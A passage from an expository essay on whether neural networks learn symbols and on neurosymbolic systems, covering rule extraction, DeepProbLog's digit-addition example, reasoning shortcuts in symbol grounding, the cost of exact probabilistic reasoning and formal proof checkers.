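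McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. The researcher has to supply the roles, so DISCOVER can confirm a guess about the structure but can't produce one. A rich set of roles can also imitate a simpler one. If a network really counted only from the left, a formula that counts from both ends could still fit it perfectly without using the extra information. The formula could also fit a network that used holographic reduced representations or a related scheme, since these are special cases of it. Finally, the formula describes the code without explaining how the network produces it. They compare this to describing the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow.

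### Three readings of the results

Yang and colleagues take their results to mean that symbols have emerged. On this reading, each side of the old dispute was partly right. The classicists were right that abstract reasoning needs symbols, and the connectionists were right that nobody has to build them in, because a network can learn them.

McCoy and colleagues prefer Smolensky's more cautious view from 1988, that networks come close to being symbol systems without ever quite being them. One of their reasons is that their edits work only 90 per cent of the time. This is a weak argument, because an edit can also fail when the formula is slightly wrong or the researchers chose the wrong roles. Their more interesting reason comes from the extra network, which had trained only on GPT-OSS's real activity. It reconstructed complicated sentences from that activity 71 per cent of the time, but from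 the formula's output 96 per cent of the time. They conclude that the real activity contains an imperfect version of the structure that the formula states exactly. Another possibility is that the structure is exact, but the activity at a full stop also contains other things, such as preparations for the next sentence, that interfere with the reconstruction.

The strongest evidence that the symbols are approximate comes from the errors in the other studies. A vision-language model mixes up objects more often when they look alike, and a language model confuses two people when their tags are too similar. A computer program does not confuse two records because their contents are alike, so someone who knew only the symbolic description of these models could not predict which mistakes they would make.

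Fodor and Pylyshyn could offer a third reading, that the networks merely implement the kind of system they said was necessary. Experiments that edit a network's activity make this more plausible than it was in 1990, when Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a tensor product doesn't really contain its parts, so the parts can't cause anything. But when a researcher subtracts one part from the activity of GPT-OSS, the model's answer changes as one would predict from removing that part.

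But if these networks were implementations in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, their details would be irrelevant to a theory of how they reason. The similarity errors suggest that the details matter, as does the fact that the small transformer kept its shortcut alongside the general rule. The networks also lack the guarantee of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, since in Li and Webb's experiments the same architecture could be systematic or not, depending on its training data.

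## Systems built from a network and a symbolic reasoner

Engineers who need symbols in a network can decide before training which units stand for which symbols, and connect those units to a reasoner that applies explicit rules. Researchers call the combination a neurosymbolic system. Each symbol gets its own unit, as in the grandmother-cell theory, and the reasoner treats that unit's activity as the symbol. But the engineer chose the labels, and training adjusts the weights without regard to them.

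### Rules written into the units

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) turned rules into a network, trained it on examples, and then turned the trained network back into rules.

The method encodes the rule "if B and C, then A" by giving A a unit with strong connections from the units for B and C, and a threshold that neither can reach alone. With weights of 4 and a threshold of 6, for example, B alone supplies 4 and leaves A off, while B and C together supply 8 and switch it on. A condition that has to be false gets a strong negative weight. The method also adds weak connections from other units, so training can pick up conditions missing from the rule.

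One of their tests was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, required certain DNA letters at two contact sites, minus-10 and minus-35 (named after their positions before the start of the gene), and other letters that affect the twist of the molecule. The data contained 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The rules alone rejected all 106 because they required exact matches and real promoters vary.

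Training loosened the rules, but the result was about 3,000 weights. To get rules back, one could list every set of incoming connections strong enough to switch a unit on. A unit with n connections has 2ⁿ sets to check, and even a restricted search produced about 300 rules per task. Towell and Shavlik instead grouped connections with similar weights and gave each group its average weight. Suppose a unit has three connections of weight 6.1, four of weight 1.1 and a threshold of 11. Two strong connections supply 12.2, which is enough, but one strong connection and all four weak ones supply only 10.5. The weak connections therefore never matter, and the rule is that the unit switches on when at least two of the three strong connections are active.

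This method produced nine rules for promoters. On new sequences, they were about as accurate as the network and more accurate than the rules from three purely symbolic learning methods. The nine rules also showed that the network had learned to ignore the rules about the molecule's twist.

### Whether the units keep their meaning

The nine rules still use the names "minus-10" and "minus-35" for units whose weights have changed. Towell and Shavlik assume that training does not significantly alter what the units mean. The meanings usually seemed stable in the networks they examined, but they note that Richard Sutton's 1986 work suggests this may not be true in general.

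Suppose that training also makes the minus-10 unit respond to a pattern elsewhere in the sequence that is common in promoters. The extracted rule would include this pattern and still end with "then minus-10". The rules would still correctly predict when the unit is active and what the network outputs, but they would be useless as a biological explanation, because a biologist would misread this one as a claim about the contact site. If a unit takes its input directly from the DNA sequence, comparing its conditions before and after training can reveal the problem. This is harder for units further up, because their conditions are other units whose meanings may also have changed.

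The rules are also a poor guide to the network's mistakes, because they usually don't reproduce them. On the training examples, the rules gave the same answer as the network 99 per cent of the time for promoters and 93 per cent of the time on a second DNA task. When the network was wrong, agreement fell to 10 and 31 per cent, though these two figures are rough because there were few such cases. Towell and Shavlik think that extraction removes weak connections that reflect accidents in the training data. That would make the rules predict better than the network in some cases but describe it less accurately.

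Starting from wrong rules can also do harm. In an artificial task, the correct rule was that exactly two of six features are present. When the researchers gave the network a starting rule with an irrelevant feature in place of one of the six, it could not learn even its training examples, although an ordinary network with random starting weights could learn the task. *Connectionist Theory Refinement* adds that these networks can't acquire new rules, because the starting rules fix their layout, and that they generalise worse when the starting rules are incomplete. It also lists practical successes, including controlling a chemical plant and monitoring heart patients.

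### Networks that output probabilities for symbols

Many later systems keep the rules outside the network. The network receives raw input, such as an image, and outputs a probability for each possible symbol. A separate reasoner applies the rules to the symbols and computes the probability of each answer. Only the output units have assigned meanings, so the hidden layers can use any code, including one with polysemantic units.

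In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) built such a system on ProbLog, a programming language for rules with probabilities. In their main example, the system learns to add two handwritten digits. An explicit rule defines the sum as the digit in the first image plus the digit in the second. Each training example is a pair of images labelled only with the sum of the two digits, so the network never receives a label for a single digit.

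Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.2 of being a 1. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The reasoner treats the two readings as independent and multiplies their probabilities.

| | Second image is 0 (0.3) | Second image is 1 (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| First image is 0 (0.8) | 0.24 (sum 0) | 0.56 (sum 1) |
| First image is 1 (0.2) | 0.06 (sum 1) | 0.14 (sum 2) |

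Two of the combinations add up to 1, so the probability that the sum is 1 is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

If the label for this pair is 1, training has to raise that probability. Write a₀ and a₁ for the first image's probabilities of being 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ for the second image's. Then

P(sum is 1) = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀

A small increase in a₀ raises P by 0.7 times as much, because b₁ is 0.7. The same increase in a₁ raises P by only 0.3 times as much. The error therefore pushes the network towards classifying the first image as a 0 and, by the same reasoning, the second as a 1. The reasoner only has to supply these numbers, which ordinary gradient descent then uses to adjust the network's weights.

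The reasoner turns a label for the sum into approximate labels for the digits. If the sum is known to be 1, the probability that the first image is a 0 is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. The network alone had given this a probability of 0.80. The effect on the network is the same as if someone had labelled the image "0, with 90 per cent confidence".

With enough different sums, only one reading of the digits fits them all. A sum of 0 can only come from two 0s, so the network learns from those pairs what a 0 looks like. It can then learn what a 7 looks like from a pair that contains a 0 and adds up to 7.

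Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that had one output for each of the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate. With a small change to the program, it could add three-digit numbers after training only on single digits, though somewhat less accurately, because mistakes on individual digits accumulate. In another test, the program contained a sorting procedure, and the network only had to decide whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error. Lake and Baroni's networks had failed on commands that needed longer outputs than any in training. In DeepProbLog, the program handles the repetition, so the network doesn't have to learn how to deal with different lengths.

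### Symbol grounding and reasoning shortcuts

The digit network learned the right meanings because the sums allowed no others. Getting a network to assign the right meanings to symbols is a special case of what Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes it as the problem of connecting low-level perceptual data with abstract concepts. It argues that many tasks don't provide enough information for a neurosymbolic system to learn the correct concepts. The system may then learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it gives the right answers but the network assigns unintended meanings to the symbols.

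*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that receives three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first digit plus the second equals the third. A network that reads every image as 0 never breaks the rule, because 0 + 0 = 0. The paper's other example is a driving system that has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians.

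Shortcuts also occur in trained systems. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) removed the label "6" from a set of handwritten digits and instead gave each system the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognise 6s, or it can take the shortcut of never reading an upside-down image as a 9.

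| System | Upside-down 6s not read as 9 | 6s recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without the rule | 33.0% | 0% |
| Semantic Loss | 100% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% |

Semantic Loss, which penalises a network during training for breaking a rule, satisfied this rule perfectly but recognised no 6s. Takemura and Inoue attribute their better result partly to a direct link between each output of the network and one statement in the rules. The link alone can't explain the result, because NeurASP has the same kind of link and also recognised no 6s. On a second collection of digits, the two best systems recognised only 57 and 42 per cent of the 6s.

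In a further experiment, the systems had to learn the digits 0 to 4 from four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These fix the meanings of 0 and 1 but not of the others. A network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get the last two sums right, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. NeurASP and Takemura and Inoue's method both read 41 per cent of the digits correctly, about what a network would score if it got only 0 and 1 right. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 rules out every reading but the correct one. NeurASP's accuracy then rose to 97 per cent, but the other method reached only 68 per cent and needed two more sums to get above 99, so training may not find the correct reading even when the rules allow no other.

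DeepProbLog read only 0.2 per cent of the digits correctly in this experiment, however many sums the researchers added. A shortcut can't explain this, because every way of reading the digits that satisfies the original four sums gets 0 and 1 right, which would already give about 40 per cent accuracy. Something else must have gone wrong in training or the set-up, so this result is not good evidence that DeepProbLog is especially prone to shortcuts.

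### When the rules rule out shortcuts

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, describe a way to check before training whether a set of rules allows shortcuts. They list the network's outputs and the possible labels, and look for every way of matching them that satisfies the rules. If the intended matching is the only one, there are no shortcuts.

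Suppose four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two rules require the first and last to add up to 3 and the middle two to add up to 3. Even if each label can be used only once, eight ways of matching labels to outputs satisfy both rules. One of them swaps 1 and 2, which changes neither sum.

Takemura and colleagues prove that shortcuts can be avoided only if every swap of two labels breaks a rule, but they also show that this condition is not sufficient. In their counterexample, three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Every swap of two labels breaks a rule, but shifting all three to 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 breaks none. They leave open the problem of finding a sufficient condition that is easy to check.

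Checking for shortcuts is hard in general. One alternative matching is enough to prove that shortcuts exist, and it is easy to verify once found. Proving that there are none is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Counting the shortcuts is harder still, and finding the smallest set of extra facts that removes them is NP-hard. In practice, a standard solver handled eight benchmark tasks in under a second each, although it stopped counting at 10,000 alternatives.

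| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if labels can repeat | Shortcuts if each label is used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 4, four sums | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Even and odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Coloured shapes (Kandinsky) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |

Using each label only once removed all the shortcuts in two of the eight tasks. It also rules out reading every digit as 0. It would not be enough for the simple driving example, because a network could swap the labels for pedestrians and red lights and the car would still stop for both. The high counts for the shapes and driving tasks are less certain than the counts for digits, because the researchers used only a few artificial examples and a full set of training data might exclude more alternatives. For the shapes, they also reduced the number of concepts from 18 to 8.

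### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to specify what some of the network's symbols mean. In the example with four outputs and eight matchings, two answers are enough: knowing that the first output means 0 leaves two matchings, and knowing that the second means 1 leaves only the intended one. With k shortcuts and r labels, no strategy can guarantee success with fewer than log(k + 1)/log r questions, rounded up. In the worst case, one has to ask about every output on which the matchings disagree. For the BDD-OIA driving task, the repair procedure of Takemura and colleagues had to fix all 21 outputs, so the rules did not reduce the number of concepts that needed a label. The procedure failed on a second driving task with 21 outputs, which is hard to explain because fixing all 21 by hand would leave only one matching.

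Twenty-one labels can be enough when the network already treats all pedestrians alike and only lacks the right name for them. If the network has not yet learned to group them, it needs more supervision. Concept bottleneck models train the intermediate outputs directly on human labels, but someone then has to choose the concepts and label many examples, and the system loses the advantage of learning digits from sums alone.

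*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes a compromise with one labelled example per concept, used only to choose between readings that the rules allow. It also describes an earlier method that compares inputs with typical examples, or prototypes, and avoids shortcuts if the prototypes are separate enough. Both approaches presumably work best when instances of a concept resemble one another, which is more likely for handwritten digits than for pedestrians.

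Marra and colleagues review other options. A pretrained model can name the concepts without human labels, but it may pass on its own errors. Extra rules can exclude some interpretations of the symbols, though someone has to know which rules to add. Users can also correct individual symbols while the system runs, if people understand those symbols. Rewarding the system for behaviour that people prefer is a weaker remedy, because a car can correctly stop for a pedestrian even when it has mislabelled the pedestrian.

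### The cost of exact reasoning

Two digits have only 100 possible combinations, but two ten-digit numbers have 10²⁰, because they contain 20 digits between them. To find the probability of a particular sum, the reasoner has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that produce it. This calculation, called weighted model counting, is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No known method is efficient for every set of rules, and training may require repeating the calculation for every example.

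Many sets of rules have a structure that makes the reasoner's calculation much easier. For example, children add long numbers one column at a time, carrying a 1 when necessary, and a reasoner can do the same with probabilities. For each column, it needs only the 100 possible pairs of digits and the probability that the previous column carried a 1, so adding two ten-digit numbers takes at most 2,000 combinations.

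DeepProbLog tries to reduce this computation by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that can reuse intermediate results. The time needed to run the circuit is proportional to its size, but Marra and colleagues note that for some rules the size grows exponentially. Other systems estimate the answer by sampling, stop early with upper and lower bounds on the probability, or train a second network to imitate the reasoner. These methods save time but sacrifice accuracy or guarantees. Approximation has made some large problems manageable, including protein design with several thousand interacting amino acids, so neurosymbolic systems can sometimes scale despite the worst case.

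### Differentiability and independence

Gradient descent requires knowing how the error changes when the network's outputs change, but it doesn't require every step of the reasoner to be differentiable. Marra and colleagues describe the belief that it does, which would exclude ordinary search programs and logic solvers, as a common misconception. In the digit example, training the network only required the probability that the first image was a 0 given the sum, which was about 0.90. A search program can calculate that by listing the combinations, without anyone differentiating the search.

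A network can also be trained with a solver that produces no probabilities. In abductive learning, the reasoner revises the network's symbols to fit the rules and the known answer, and the network then trains on the revised symbols as if they were labels. Other methods run the solver several times on slightly altered inputs and estimate a gradient from the differences in its outputs.

The symbols can depend on each other, although many people also believe they must be independent, as they were when the reasoner multiplied 0.8 by 0.7. Independence simplifies the calculation, but a modeller can choose a system that represents dependence between symbols directly. Even DeepProbLog, whose basic random choices are independent, can express dependence through its rules. Manhaeve and colleagues use a standard example with a burglar alarm. A burglary has a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2,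 and either one sets off the alarm, so the alarm sounds with a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. If it does, Mary hears it with a probability of 0.5 and John with 0.4, and each of them calls if they hear it. The probability that both call is 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.056. Mary calls with a probability of 0.14 and John with 0.112, so if their calls didn't depend on the same alarm and were independent, the probability that both call would be only 0.14 × 0.112, or about 0.016.

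Assuming independence can make a model's shortcuts harder to notice. Suppose two images show digits that add up to 3, and the network can tell that one is a 1 and the other a 2, but not which is which. It should give equal probability to "1 then 2" and "2 then 1". But if it has to predict each image separately, and gives each even odds of being a 1 or a 2, it also gives a quarter of the probability to "1 then 1" and a quarter to "2 then 2", so the sum has only a 50 per cent chance of being 3. The network can reduce its error by committing to one order, even the wrong one, and will then be confident in a shortcut. Emile van Krieken and colleagues showed in 2025 that the independence assumption prevents models from representing this kind of uncertainty properly. Marra and colleagues accept the result but point out that it applies only to models that make the assumption.

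### A model that writes and a program that checks

In a much looser combination, the network writes a proof or a computer program as text, and an ordinary symbolic program tests it. Marra and colleagues mention AlphaProof, a system for olympiad-level mathematics, and systems that combine language models with Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the checker rejects a proof, the network can try again. The results of the checks can also be used to train the network.

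With this arrangement, researchers don't have to find or assign symbols inside the network. The symbols are in the text, and the formal language defines what they mean. A model could represent prime numbers in a way that no researcher can locate, and the checker would still accept a correct proof about them and reject an incorrect one. The checker also tests one proposal at a time, so it doesn't have to add up the probabilities of all possible proposals. The model still has to find a valid proof, which can take a lot of computation.

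The formal statement may also fail to express what people meant. A proof guarantees only the statement that the checker received. Suppose someone formalises a theorem and by mistake restricts it to even prime numbers greater than 2. There are no such numbers, so any conclusion about them has a valid proof. The rule about upside-down 9s had the same weakness, since a network could satisfy it by ensuring that the rule's condition never applied. Similarly, if the only requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

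Mathematics is easier for a symbolic checker because the whole problem can be written in symbols. A checker for a self-driving car depends on a network to identify what is on the road. Engineers can add a "shield", a program that blocks any action that breaks a safety rule, which gives stronger protection than only penalising such actions in training. But Marra and colleagues point out that the shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the shield will let the car drive on. Symbol grounding therefore remains a problem wherever the checker's facts come from a network.

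### What the symbolic steps explain

When DeepProbLog gives a probability of 0.62 that two digits add up to 1, it can show that 0.56 came from reading them as 0 and 1, and 0.06 from reading them as 1 and 0. A user who sees that the first image is a 1 can correct that symbol and rerun the reasoner. Both are possible because the system still uses the rules when it runs. A network trained with Semantic Loss cannot break down its answers this way, because the rules affected only its training.

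The record shows exactly what the reasoner did with the symbols, but Marra and colleagues note that it does not explain how the network produced them. If the driving system has learned the shortcut, its record for a pedestrian will contain the steps "red light" and "therefore stop". Both steps occurred in the computation, but someone who read them without looking at the road would believe there had been a red light. To find out why the network produced that symbol, a researcher has to examine its hidden units and directions, as with any other network. Similarly, a proof in Lean shows why a theorem is true but not how the model found the proof.
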